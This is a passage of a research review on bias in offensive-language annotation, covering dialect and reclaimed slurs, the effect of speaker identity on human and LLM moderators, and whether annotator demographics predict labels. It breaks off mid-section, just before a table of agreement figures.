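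A single reclaimed slur accounts for some of the pattern. When the researchers left out tweets with the "-a" form of the N-word from the 2018 dataset, the correlation between the dialect and the label "hateful" fell from 0.14 to 0.05, but the correlation with "abusive" rose slightly, from 0.355 to 0.376. A special rule for that word would therefore have left most of the pattern in place.

Language models can have a similar bias. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard American English, though no one had told the models the speakers' race. Removing an author's name from a post does not make it neutral, since the dialect still suggests who the author is.

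### What happened when annotators learned the dialect

Sap and colleagues next tested whether priming annotators to think about a tweet's dialect would change how they judged it. Separate groups of Mechanical Turk workers judged 1,351 tweets in three conditions, with five workers per tweet in each condition. The control group saw only the text. In the dialect condition, a line under the tweet said that an AI system had classified it as African American English. In the race condition, a line above the tweet attributed it to a user who was "likely Black/African American".

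The instructions in both priming conditions also told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when a member of a minority uses them. They gave the "-a" form of the N-word and the suffix "-ass" as examples. Workers then said whether each tweet could offend anyone and whether it offended them personally. For the tweets in African American English, their answers were:

| | Control | Dialect | Race |
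|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend anyone: yes | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Could offend anyone: maybe | 25.1% | 22.7% | 28.4% |
| Offensive to the worker: yes | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| Offensive to the worker: maybe | 12.5% | 12.8% | 15.0% |

The share of tweets that workers thought could definitely offend someone fell by about 9 percentage points with the dialect label and 12 with the race label. Workers' personal offence fell significantly only with the race label.

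### Understanding, embarrassment or obedience

Workers may have reread the tweets by the dialect's norms, as one would hope, but Amironesei and Díaz point out that they may instead have been afraid of appearing racist. Sap and colleagues raise the same possibility, citing research on how the wish not to seem prejudiced affects people's answers. About three-quarters of their workers were White.

Some of the figures fit this less hopeful explanation. Admitting to personal offence could make a worker look prejudiced, and answers to that question changed significantly only when the researchers named the author's likely race. Some of the "yes" answers lost in the race condition also became "maybe", as one would expect if workers were hedging. However, the dialect label alone produced most of the fall in "yes" answers to the question about offending anyone. Workers answering that question were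 predicting other people's reactions, which is less embarrassing than admitting their own, although the dialect instructions also mentioned race.

Workers may also have chosen "no" simply to follow the instructions, even if they had no opinion about the dialect and no fear of seeming racist. The instructions listed particular words as harmless. In the race condition, they also included worked examples with two tweets by Black authors, both marked as not toxic, one of which contained the N-word's "-a" form. Workers were also warned that they might get fewer tasks in future if their answers were "very different from what we're looking for".

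A follow-up experiment could help separate these explanations by attaching the race label to plain insults such as "You are a moron". Workers applying the dialect's norms should still call them offensive, while workers being lenient towards Black authors might not. Comparing Black and White workers would also help, because Black workers who know the dialect should learn little from the label and would have less reason to worry about appearing racist. Sap and colleagues asked workers for their race but did not report the effect of priming separately for each group.

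Workers who simply followed the instructions could still have produced better labels, provided the instructions were right about the words. Sap and colleagues had no judgements from the people who wrote the tweets or their intended readers to compare the labels with. Their experiment shows that information about the speaker can lower offensiveness ratings, but not whether the lower ratings were more accurate.

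### The same post under another name

More recently, researchers have attached different stated speakers to the same texts, sometimes varying other details too. *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks* (Davidson, 2025) describes an especially large experiment of this kind. Thomas Davidson, also the first author of the 2017 tweet study, created 210,000 images of social media posts from fifty templates, varying six features that included the slur, the topic, the replies and the post's author. The post's author was a Black or White man or woman, identifiable by name and face, or an anonymous account with a default picture. The slurs included the "-a" form of the N-word. Each of 1,854 American adults saw fifteen pairs of posts and chose the one more likely to break a policy taken from X, formerly Twitter.

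When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took about 4.5 seconds longer to choose, roughly 40% of the median decision time. This suggests that they relied on the slur when it distinguished the posts and otherwise looked for other clues. The written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro followed a similar pattern. When two posts were equally offensive, the model typically wrote that both broke the policy and then cited other details, sometimes including the author's identity.

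An earlier paper from the project, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o took the author's race into account when judging racist language and reclaimed slurs, much as the human participants did. This is better evidence than the priming experiment that people apply a different standard to reclaimed slurs. The policy did not mention reclaimed slurs, and because six features varied at once, participants would have found it harder to guess what Davidson wanted. They may still have been reluctant to pick a post as the worse one when it had a Black face beside it. The design also records only which of two posts seemed worse, so it cannot show how many posts would change from "violation" to "no violation" under another name.

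Davidson compared more models in *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (2025). Larger and more advanced models made judgements close to those of the participants, but demographic biases persisted, particularly in smaller models. Added prompt instructions could increase the models' sensitivity to context but could not remove it.

Identifying the speaker can also harm the people it is supposed to help. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements*, tested four open-source models that accept both text and images. The models were far more likely to rate an utterance "very offensive" when it came from a Black persona than when the same words came from an Asian one. Describing the speaker in words produced a larger gap than showing a picture.

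Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, found a bias in the opposite direction, against the more privileged speaker. They gave five models 400 jokes that mentioned no social group, presented each as one person speaking to another, and then swapped the two people's identities. The models judged the speaker's intent malicious 46% of the time when an able-bodied person told the joke to a physically disabled person, and 21% of the time when the roles were reversed. They did so 52% of the time when a wealthy person told the joke to a poor person, and 31% of the time when the roles were reversed. The models could have answered "uncertain" but rarely did.

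Kim and colleagues also tested jokes about groups to which neither person belonged. When a White speaker told a Black listener a joke about Chinese people, the models rated it malicious 73% of the time, compared with 44% when a Black speaker told it to a White listener. They conclude that models use identity as a substitute for evidence of harm. This is convincing for the jokes that mention no group, because nothing in them suggests hostility to, for example, disabled people. It is less certain for the jokes about Chinese people. If offence depends on power, as Popa-Wyatt holds for slurs, a White American's joke about Chinese people might reasonably count as worse than a Black American's. Kim and colleagues accept that a fair model would not treat every speaker identically. They want models to express uncertainty when they are given only a joke and the identities of the speaker and listener.

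The two studies used different models and tasks, so both sets of results could be right. Together they give reason to doubt that telling a model about the speaker will reliably bring its labels closer to how the target group understands the words.

### Invented scenes and generic people

Many of the people and scenes in these studies are invented. In COBRA, GPT-3.5 generated both the White speaker and Black listener and the explanation that the remark was a microaggression, so its associations shaped both the case and the label. Human annotators checked that the contexts were plausible, but plausible contexts may not be typical. Zhou and colleagues kept a scene in which a mayor says in public that Black people are not human, because they judged it unlikely but possible. They acknowledge that machine-written data may neglect the speech of minorities. Building ModelCitizens, a later dataset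 that adds conversational context to posts, also required deciding how well a constructed exchange could represent a real one.

The identities are often little more than stereotypes. COBRA's speakers include "a white person" and "a Black woman" with no job, history or relationship to the listener, and Zhou and colleagues warn that such labels can encourage essentialism, the belief that all members of a group share inherent qualities. Davidson chose the first names that people most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender, which makes the cue clear but leaves out people whose names don't suggest their race. In the priming experiment, the statement that an author was "likely Black" was based entirely on the words of one tweet. Among tweets by people who had stated their race, the dialect estimate had a correlation of only 0.21 with being Black. Workers could mark an estimate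 as wrong, but they had to judge it from the same words.

Moderators would seldom have the context that these researchers supplied. Platforms don't record, for example, that the person saying "let it go" owns the broken cup. Each remark in COBRA has a specific listener, whereas a public post may have thousands of readers with different relationships to its author. Davidson's images are closer to what a moderator sees, with a name, a picture, a reply and a number of likes. A profile may also include a biography, which researchers have tried giving to classifiers. An anonymous account may have none of this information, and the moderator then has to infer the speaker's identity from the words, including the dialect features that were associated with more offensive labels in the 2017 and 2018 datasets.

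## Do annotators from different social groups label differently?

Even when developers know who wrote a post, they have to choose who labels it. This choice matters mainly if different groups of annotators give different labels on average. To test whether they do, researchers have shown the same texts to people of different races, genders, ages, nationalities and beliefs. They have found many differences, but most are small, and some reverse when the texts or the question change.

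### Race, politics and belief

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tried to separate who annotators are from what they believe. They had 641 Americans on Mechanical Turk rate 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts were anti-Black, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Five were in African American English, and five, such as a complaint about mosquito bites, contained swear words but insulted no group. The participants then answered questionnaires about seven attitudes. One questionnaire, the Modern Racism Scale, measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

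For the anti-Black posts, the strongest correlations between annotators' views and their ratings were:

| Annotator's views | Rated offensive | Rated racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |

Race mattered much less. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and White annotators rated them 3.59. If the two groups had been the same size, this gap would have corresponded to a correlation of only about 0.15. The gap between women and men was about as large. Black and White annotators did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts.

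These figures probably exaggerate the influence of belief. One of the posts claimed that "Anti-Black racism isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees will tend to score high on the Modern Racism Scale and is unlikely to call the post racist, so the scale and the rating partly measure the same opinion. Participants also answered the questionnaires after rating the posts, so the posts may have affected their answers. Identity and belief are also related. If being Black in the United States shapes what a person believes about racism, some of the effect of race will show up as an effect of belief.

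Sap and colleagues expected White annotators to rate African American English as more offensive than Black annotators would, but found no significant difference. They then ran a larger test with 571 posts and 173 annotators, assigning two Black people, two White liberals and two White conservatives to each post. Race again made no significant difference to ratings of the dialect, but conservatives rated these posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The gap in racism ratings was more than twice as large for posts with the "-a" form of the N-word. With only about 35 Black annotators, the test could have missed a modest racial difference. Still, the result makes it less likely that developers could remove the dialect bias in older datasets just by hiring more Black annotators.

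Conservative annotators tended to be more lenient than others towards anti-Black posts and stricter towards African American English. They were also stricter about swearing, although belief in traditional values predicted those ratings better than politics did.

### A sample that matches the population

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) used a sample that matched the US population in sex, age and race, because Mechanical Turk workers are not typical Americans. For the offensiveness part of the dataset, POPQUORN, 262 people rated 1,500 Reddit comments on a five-point scale. Each person rated about 50 comments, for a total of 13,036 ratings. Pei and Jurgens favoured borderline comments, where they expected an annotator's background to matter most.

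Black annotators' ratings were about 0.29 points higher than White annotators', after adjusting for gender, age and education. Compared with the youngest adults, people aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher, and people over 65 gave ratings 0.12 points higher. Annotators in their late twenties and thirties were the most lenient. Neither the 0.02-point difference between men and women nor the differences by education were significant.

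Pei and Jurgens also compared each racial group's average ratings with the scores that earlier annotators had given the same comments. The correlation was 0.66 for White annotators and about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators, and they took this as a sign that the earlier annotators were mostly White. Group size could also explain the gap. Each comment had about nine ratings, so in a representative sample about six would come from White annotators and often only one from a Black annotator. A single rating is noisier than an average of six, so it would correlate less with the earlier scores even if the groups agreed perfectly.

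### Fifty ratings from one harsh annotator

Pei and Jurgens obtained these differences from a mixed-effects regression, a common method for data in which many people each rate many items. In its full form, it treats a rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + effects of the annotator's groups + comment's baseline + annotator's baseline + remainder

The baselines are called random intercepts. The comment's baseline accounts for how offensive people generally find that comment. Without it, a group whose members happened to receive nastier comments would look stricter than it is. The annotator's baseline accounts for how strict that person is in general. Without it, the regression treats 50 ratings from one harsh annotator as 50 independent pieces of evidence about how race, age and gender are related to ratings.

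Pei and Jurgens included a baseline for each comment but not for each annotator. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) repeated the analysis with both, and no demographic effect remained significant. The estimates hardly changed. The gap between Black and Asian annotators, for example, went from 0.18 to 0.19 points, but its standard error rose from 0.04 to 0.16. The plausible range for the true gap was roughly −0.13 to 0.50, so Black annotators could have been slightly more lenient than Asian annotators or considerably stricter.

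A sample of 262 people is too small to measure an effect of this size, so this result does not show that race has no effect. The repeated analysis also compared each racial group with Asian annotators, so it did not directly test the larger gap between Black and White annotators. Maurer and colleagues' main analysis did use White annotators as the reference group, and no effect of race stood out. But it searched through 455 possible effects with a method that deliberately shrinks small, uncertain ones towards zero. It remains uncertain whether Black Americans in general find Reddit comments more offensive than White Americans do.

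The one age effect that stood out in the main analysis was that hateful words made more difference to older annotators' ratings than to younger annotators'. This suggests that older people may react more strongly to particular words without being stricter about everything.

### Comments about the annotators' own groups

Most comments in a general sample are not about the annotator's own group, so Goyal, Rosen and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw designed a study around comments that were (*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, 2022). They recruited what they call specialised rater pools, one of African American annotators and one of LGBTQ annotators, along with a control pool of people who were neither. They selected 25,500 comments from news sites, a third mentioning African Americans, a third mentioning LGBTQ people and a third mentioning neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment,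 producing 382,500 sets of ratings.

The table shows how each specialised pool's odds of applying a label compared with the control pool's:

| Label | African American pool | LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1% higher (not significant) | 4% higher |
| Identity attack | 6% higher | 10% higher |
| Insult | 6% lower | 8% higher |
| Profanity | 5% higher | 4% higher |
| Threat | 40% higher | 22% higher |

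Most of these differences are tiny, and even the largest involves few comments, because threats were rare. If the control pool marked 10 comments in 1,000 as threats, 40% higher odds would mean about 14. With so much data, even small differences can be statistically significant. The regression also lacked a separate baseline for each annotator, so it probably overstates how certain these differences are, as in the original POPQUORN analysis.

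The pools differed little on average but much more on some individual comments. For about 12% of comments, a specialised pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. The specialised pool's rating was higher about as often as it was lower. About 71% of the comments with such gaps mentioned an identity, compared with half of those on which the pools' averages were the same. Two random panels of five people would also sometimes differ by a full point, so annotator identity cannot account for all of the 12%.

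Goyal and colleagues give examples of comments with the largest gaps between annotator pools. One commenter remarked that a news story had left out that the killer was Black and the victims were White, adding "Jus' sayin'". All five African American annotators called this toxic, and nobody in the control pool did. Another commenter sarcastically predicted that a White man who had shot two police officers would be described as mentally ill and not as a terrorist. All five control annotators called that toxic, and none of the African American annotators did. Four of the five control annotators, but no LGBTQ annotators, found "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic.

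In the comment about the killer, annotators from the target group apparently recognised an insinuation that outsiders missed. In the comment about gay relatives, the outsiders may have reacted to the mention of sexuality itself. This explanation would fit a pattern that *Variationist* (2024) reports in another dataset, where the word "gay" was more strongly associated with hateful labels from straight annotators than with those from gay or bisexual annotators.

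### Offensiveness in 21 countries

All these annotators lived in the United States. To compare countries, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries across eight world regions for *D3CODE*. Each person rated 40 of 4,554 English-language comments, and at least three people from every region rated each comment.

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, a companion paper by Davani, Díaz and colleagues, reports the regional averages. On a five-point scale starting at 0, participants from Arab countries gave the highest average rating, 1.19, followed by Latin Americans with 1.13. Oceania and a region made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam shared the lowest average, 0.80. These differences remained after the researchers controlled separately for age, gender and social status. They were somewhat smaller, but still significant, among the half of participants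 who received a definition of extremely offensive language.

Countries in the same region could differ a lot. China's average was below 0.6, far lower than any other country's. Davani and colleagues suggest that this may be due to Chinese norms or to the sample's unusual age profile, as two-thirds of the Chinese participants were between 30 and 50.

Comments that named a social group divided the regions most. The researchers took each region's majority label for a comment and calculated the standard deviation across regions. It averaged 0.47 for comments that mentioned a gender, sexual orientation or religion, 0.41 for comments chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, and 0.31 for comments chosen for their moral language. One commenter asked whether Americans' growing support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Majorities in the Arab, Latin American, North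 American and Indian regions found the comment offensive, while majorities in the other four regions did not.

A regional majority could be two people out of three, so some of this variation is chance. The comments were all in English and came from datasets of mostly Western discussions. About 6% of the time, North Americans said they did not understand a comment, compared with about 2% for participants from Sub-Saharan Africa. Command of English is unlikely to explain this, so the groups may differ in how willing they are to admit confusion. Davani and colleagues did not ask about caste or about sexual orientation, which could be dangerous to disclose in some countries. Their data therefore can't be used to test whether gay people in Brazil and Germany judge a comment about gay people the same way.

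### Moral values and nationality

Participants in D3CODE also completed a questionnaire about six moral values, two of which helped to explain the regional differences. Care is concern about emotional and physical harm to others, and Purity is concern about bodily and spiritual contamination. People who scored one point above their country's average for Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and those who scored one point above it for Purity rated them 0.05 points more offensive.

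Davani and colleagues conclude that an individual's values matter more than the values typical of their country, but their figures for Care support this less clearly than the authors suggest. A one-point difference in a country's average Care score went with a 0.27-point difference in ratings, which is larger than the individual effect. The country effect was not significant, but with only 21 countries the estimate is very uncertain. Other results support the conclusion better. Country and region together accounted for less than 4% of the variation in ratings. When Maurer and colleagues randomly split the D3CODE annotators in half and analysed each half separately, Care was the only personal characteristic with a clear effect of its own in both.

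However, people with shared values did not always make similar judgements. The researchers sorted participants with similar moral profiles into six clusters. Members of one cluster, who gave most of the values low scores, agreed with each other more than people from any single region did. Members of another cluster agreed with each other less than they did with people outside it. Moral questionnaires may help explain disagreement, but sorting annotators by their answers would not reliably produce panels that agree.

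### Why a group can seem both stricter and more lenient

In POPQUORN, Black annotators appeared to be stricter than White annotators about ordinary Reddit comments. Yet annotators are often more lenient than outsiders about posts concerning their own group. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), out-group annotators gave higher toxicity ratings than in-group annotators to content targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to content targeting Asian people. Outsiders can thus miss or exaggerate harm, judged by the target group's own ratings. The POPQUORN result is weak, which removes part of the contradiction, but Black annotators in *Annotators with Attitudes* also found anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than White annotators did.

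The choice of texts probably explains much of the rest. Suppose 100 posts mention a group. Only members of the group object to 10 coded insults, only outsiders object to 15 harmless posts that name the group, and everyone agrees about the other 75. The members will look more lenient overall. If a researcher replaces 10 of the uncontroversial posts with coded insults, the members will look stricter, though nobody has changed their mind. The five anti-Black posts in *Annotators with Attitudes* were all hostile, so outsiders could not overreact to a harmless mention of Black people. News comments that mention an identity can produce both kinds of disagreement, and the specialised pools disagreed with the control pool in both directions.

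Researchers also tend to pick texts on which groups are likely to differ. POPQUORN favoured borderline comments, and half of D3CODE consists of comments that had divided earlier annotators. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) uses only ambiguous posts that someone with experience of belonging to the targeted group would plausibly read differently, and it describes its effects as an upper bound on those in a general collection. Differences between groups are therefore probably smaller in an ordinary social media feed than in some of these studies.

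The question annotators are asked also affects their labels. The clearest evidence comes from the specialised pools, where the same annotators judged the same comments for different labels. The African American pool was less likely than the control pool to call a comment an insult but more likely to call it an identity attack. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, race predicted how offensive people found the anti-Black posts but not how racist they found them. People who are used to abuse may also look stricter when asked about offence than when asked about toxicity, because they may find a comment offensive without expecting it to drive anyone away. This could help reconcile POPQUORN, which asked about offence, with ModelCitizens, but testing it would require a study that varied only the question.

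Outsiders' beliefs could also contribute, if they differed between studies. Conservative outsiders would tend to miss anti-Black hostility and over-flag African American English. *ModelCitizens* suggests that Americans may also have become especially sensitive about certain groups and so overestimate harm to them. If they are less sensitive about Asian people, that could explain why outsiders were not stricter about content targeting that group. Testing this would require measuring annotators' beliefs and showing them harmless posts about a group as well as hostile ones. *Annotators with Attitudes* measured beliefs but included no category of harmless posts about Black people.

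Any comparison between annotators needs to account for the target of the post. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024) examined annotator and target characteristics together and found widespread biases that varied markedly in strength. A single figure for how strict Black, female or older annotators are would average over these combinations of annotator and target.

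### Disagreements that cancel out

If women rate a sexist joke as more offensive than men do, and men rate a joke about men as more offensive than women do, the two groups' averages across both jokes could be identical. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) introduces a measure that avoids this cancellation by examining polarisation in each comment's ratings separately. Ratings are polarised when they cluster at two separate points on the scale, such as 1 and 5. If the members of each group mostly agree with each other, dividing the ratings by group should remove more of the polarisation than dividing them at random.

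Across four datasets about toxicity, hate speech and the safety of chatbot replies, this measure consistently linked polarisation to gender and race. The link was stronger for groups that were further apart, such as very religious and non-religious annotators. Maurer and colleagues analysed three subsets of one of these datasets and found no effect of gender or race alone that recurred in all three. The two results are compatible because a group can disagree with others on many comments without being stricter on average.

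Differences between groups did not explain all polarisation. In the two datasets with only about five annotators per comment, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos tried every possible way of forming groups of at least three, and for some comments no group was free of polarisation. They suspect that such small panels lacked the people who would have formed a coherent group. According to their simulations, up to 20 annotators per comment are enough for reliable estimates, but many datasets have only three to five.

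Other recent results also suggest that annotators from different groups react differently to particular content. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a collection of social media comments, Maurer and colleagues found that older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. An average for older people would hide both patterns. In D3CODE, women appeared to give higher ratings than men to comments containing slurs related to prostitution. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) likewise treats race-linked differences as differences in which cues go with a higher hate-speech rating, not as fixed traits of White or non-White annotators.

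Findings this specific are easy to get wrong. When the annotators in D3CODE were randomly split in half, only about half of the effects that Maurer and colleagues found appeared in both halves, even though everyone had rated comments from the same collection under the same instructions. Inspection of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus showed that Hindu annotators had seemed to react differently to slang and misspellings only because of the comments they happened to receive.

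Members of a group also disagree with each other. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), which concerns emotion rather than offence, in-group annotators tended to agree with each other about tweets in African American English more than out-group annotators did. Agreement across all annotators was still low (average Cohen's kappa of 0.32). *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* criticises comparisons between White and non-White annotators for assuming that all people of colour experience hate similarly. It also anticipates disagreement about slurs within the same community, which an in-group average would hide.

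## How well does group membership predict a person's judgement?

Because members of a group often disagree with each other, knowing an annotator's group may be little help in predicting that annotator's label. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, separate group differences from individual ones by treating each judgement as a sum:

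judgement = baseline for the text + group shift + individual residual

The judgement is 1 if the annotator calls the text offensive and 0 if not. The baseline is the share of a broad pool of annotators who would call it offensive. The group shift is how much higher or lower that share is among people with the annotator's demographic profile. The residual is everything else that affected this person's answer, such as temperament, past experience or a misread word. Among people with the same profile, the residuals average zero.

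The difference between groups' judgements can vary from text to text. Japanese annotators were generally less likely than others to call texts offensive, but in one example a Japanese annotator objected to a post that most annotators found inoffensive, plausibly because the topic is historically sensitive in Japan.

### A shift of ten points

Suppose 40% of all annotators would call a post offensive, but 50% of one group would. The baseline is 0.40 and the group's shift is 0.10. Each member answers 0 or 1, so the residual is either −0.50 or +0.50, and the residual variance, σ², is 0.50² = 0.25.

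Someone who knows about the shift will predict 0.50 for each member and have an average squared error of 0.25. Ignoring the shift and predicting 0.40 adds 0.10², or 0.01, which raises the error to 0.26. Knowing the group therefore reduces the error by only about 4%.

Now suppose a researcher wants to predict the average answer of n members. If their residuals are independent, the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances, and dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n²:

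variance of the average = nσ² / n² = σ² / n

With 50 members, the residual variance falls from 0.25 to 0.005, so the error is 0.005 for the person who knows about the shift and 0.015 for the person who ignores it. The shift is the same size as before, but knowing about it now removes two-thirds of the error.

This depends on the residuals being independent. If all 50 annotators came from the same online forum, they might share an outlook that their demographic profiles do not record. A correlation of 0.05 between their residuals would raise the variance of the average from 0.005 to about 0.017, and recruiting more people from the forum could not bring it below 0.0125. The shared outlook would then be easy to mistake for a group shift.

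### How large the measured shifts are

Wang and colleagues measured how much of annotators' disagreement about the same text each demographic attribute could explain in POPQUORN, D3CODE and DICES, which contains chatbot conversations rated for safety. They corrected for chance differences between small groups. No attribute explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES. Two annotators from the same group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

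These figures make the differences between groups look smaller than they are. If the group in the example makes up half of the annotators, 50% of its members object to the post and 30% of everyone else does. Group membership then explains only about 4% of the variation. Two people from the same half agree 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for two people from different halves, so a 20-point difference between groups produces only a four-point gap in agreement. The measured figures are also averages over all texts, so they can hide a few texts that divide groups sharply.

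### Individual predictions and population estimates

Wang and colleagues tested whether language models could use demographic information by prompting nine models and training four. They gave some versions only the text, gave others the annotator's profile as well, and had a third set reason about how the profile might affect the annotator's reaction. They scored individual predictions by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on the texts a person called offensive and the texts they did not. Random guessing would score about 0.5. For the population estimates, they measured the squared difference between the predicted and actual share of annotators who found a text offensive.

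| | Text only | With profile | With profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy, prompted models | 0.587 | 0.589 | 0.588 |
| Individual accuracy, trained models | 0.583 | 0.580 | 0.565 |
| Population error, prompted models | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
| Population error, trained models | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

Profiles barely changed individual accuracy but clearly reduced the population error. The models are well behind today's best, but a stronger model could not do much better with any single attribute, because people who share that attribute disagree too much.

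The improvement in population estimates is surprising, because group shifts should roughly cancel out across the whole pool. Wang and colleagues attribute part of it to the models' tendency to overestimate agreement among annotators. Without profiles, the prompted and trained models together predicted that 37% of the texts would draw objections from fewer than 10% of annotators. With profiles, that share fell to about 26%, closer to the true figure of 17%.

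Profiles may also improve the results simply by making the model's answers vary. A model that sees only the text has little basis for answering differently for different annotators, so the average of its yes-or-no answers will tend towards 0 or 1. Varied answers bring the average closer to a realistic split, even if the model has learned little about the groups. Repeating the test with randomly shuffled profiles would show how much of the improvement depends on the profiles being correct.

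Models did better when they estimated the population's split directly than when they simulated individuals and averaged the results. The lowest error was 0.037 for direct estimates and 0.075 for averaging. A developer who wants to know how divisive a post will be may therefore not need to simulate individuals.

The models were much worse at identifying which texts would draw an unusual reaction from a group. The best version beat chance by less than four percentage points in predicting the direction of such reactions. Its reasoning could also rely on stereotypes. In one case it correctly inferred that a Canadian might object to a post attacking Canadians, but also suggested that women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offence.

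### Familiar annotators and strangers

The ecological fallacy is inferring how an individual behaves from the average behaviour of a group. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group information helps a system predict a person's labels when it already has examples of them. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 American annotators, about 22 each. Their basic model had a shared part that processed the comment and a separate output layer for each annotator. They then added a layer shared by all annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation, testing one attribute at a time. As a control, they assigned annotators to random groups of the same sizes.

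Using the annotators' real groups did not significantly improve predictions compared with using random groups or no groups. For women, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 62.2 and 62.4 out of 100 in all three versions. The researchers point out that the dataset used a broad notion of toxicity and did not focus on comments about the annotators' own groups, where they would expect group information to help more.

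In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) found a reason why demographic information can seem to help predict a person's judgement when it does not. They trained Meta's open-weight language model Llama 3 on five datasets with a total of 147,297 labels, including POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (race, age, gender and education), an ID number, or both.

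The attributes helped the model predict how familiar annotators would label new texts. The annotators' ID numbers helped much more, and adding the attributes to them made no substantial difference. For new annotators, the attributes gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

Most of the benefit for familiar annotators came from people whose combination of attributes was unique. POPQUORN's offensiveness annotators included 17 White women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one Black man in his early thirties who had not finished high school. Because that description fits only him, the model can learn how he labels without learning anything about Black men, people in their thirties or people without a high-school diploma. The poor results for new annotators make this explanation more likely than another that Orlikowski and colleagues mention, that people with rare profiles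 have had experiences that shape their judgements more strongly.

In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, partly from the same toxicity data as the 2023 study. They argue that about 20 labels per person are too few to train a separate output layer for each annotator, and that single attributes are too coarse. Their model uses each annotator's whole combination of attributes, including political ideology, and learns similar representations for annotators who label alike. Its F1 scores were 0.725 for hate speech and 0.645 for toxicity, compared with 0.608 and 0.543 for a model with separate layers.

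That comparison probably overstates the value of demographics. With two other text encoders, the components that turn words into numbers, a text-only model reached about 0.70 for hate speech, and the demographic model's advantage across both tasks shrank to between one and four points. Zhang and Çöltekin also divided the data by text, so practically every annotator in the hate-speech test had already appeared in training. Because the data included even more attributes per person, the combinations may again have identified individual annotators.

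*When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) avoided this problem by testing models on new annotators as well as new comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. It also tested the effect of shuffling the demographic attributes among annotators. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a text with a hateful label above one with a non-hateful label. In the four set-ups the paper highlights, the real attributes changed AUC by between −0.01 and +1.28 percentage points, while the shuffled attributes lowered it in all four. The largest gain took AUC from 64.7% to 66.0%. Group membership therefore provides only a little information about how new annotators will judge a text.

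Cai and Zafarani found that demographics helped more when the training annotators mostly agreed and the test annotators did not. Consistent training labels probably make group patterns easier to learn, and demographics can help only if the text alone doesn't determine the judgement. Merely describing the annotator in a prompt was unreliable, and lowered AUC in five of six tests with three older language models.

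### Intersecting identities

Groups such as "women" or "Black annotators" may predict poorly because they are too broad. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used the term intersectionality to describe how combinations of identities create experiences that no single identity accounts for. For example, a Black woman's reaction to a misogynistic joke about Black women may not be the average Black reaction plus the average female one. Orlikowski and colleagues tested only single attributes in their 2023 study and named this as a possible reason for their negative result. They used combinations in their 2025 study, but these still did not help predict new annotators' judgements.

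However, most datasets are too small to test combinations of demographic traits properly. POPQUORN's categories for gender, race, age and education allow 900 combinations, but only 262 people rated its comments for offensiveness. D3CODE's categories for country, age, gender and social status allow 1,890 combinations for 4,309 people. Most combinations will have very few members, so a model can't easily distinguish what is typical of the combination from what is typical of the person.

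Choosing a few combinations in advance would make the problem more manageable. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, did this for political images, using about 82,000 ratings by 5,575 American adults. She compared, for example, Democratic women with Republican men. She found that the identities that divide viewers vary from image to image. Her classifier predicts how favourably people rate an image, not whether it offends them, so the method would need a separate test on offensive language.

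### Three slurs and 21 annotators

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Christina Chance and colleagues tested how much members of a group agree about slurs against it. They collected about 12,000 posts from X, added examples from existing datasets, and used the classifier Detoxify to find posts that scored very high or very low as identity attacks. From these they chose 300 posts, 100 each for the N-word, the F-word (a slur for gay men) and the B-word. Each of the 21 annotators labelled the 100 posts for one slur and belonged to a community that has reclaimed that slur.

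The annotators answered seven questions about each post, one of them optional. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for each question:

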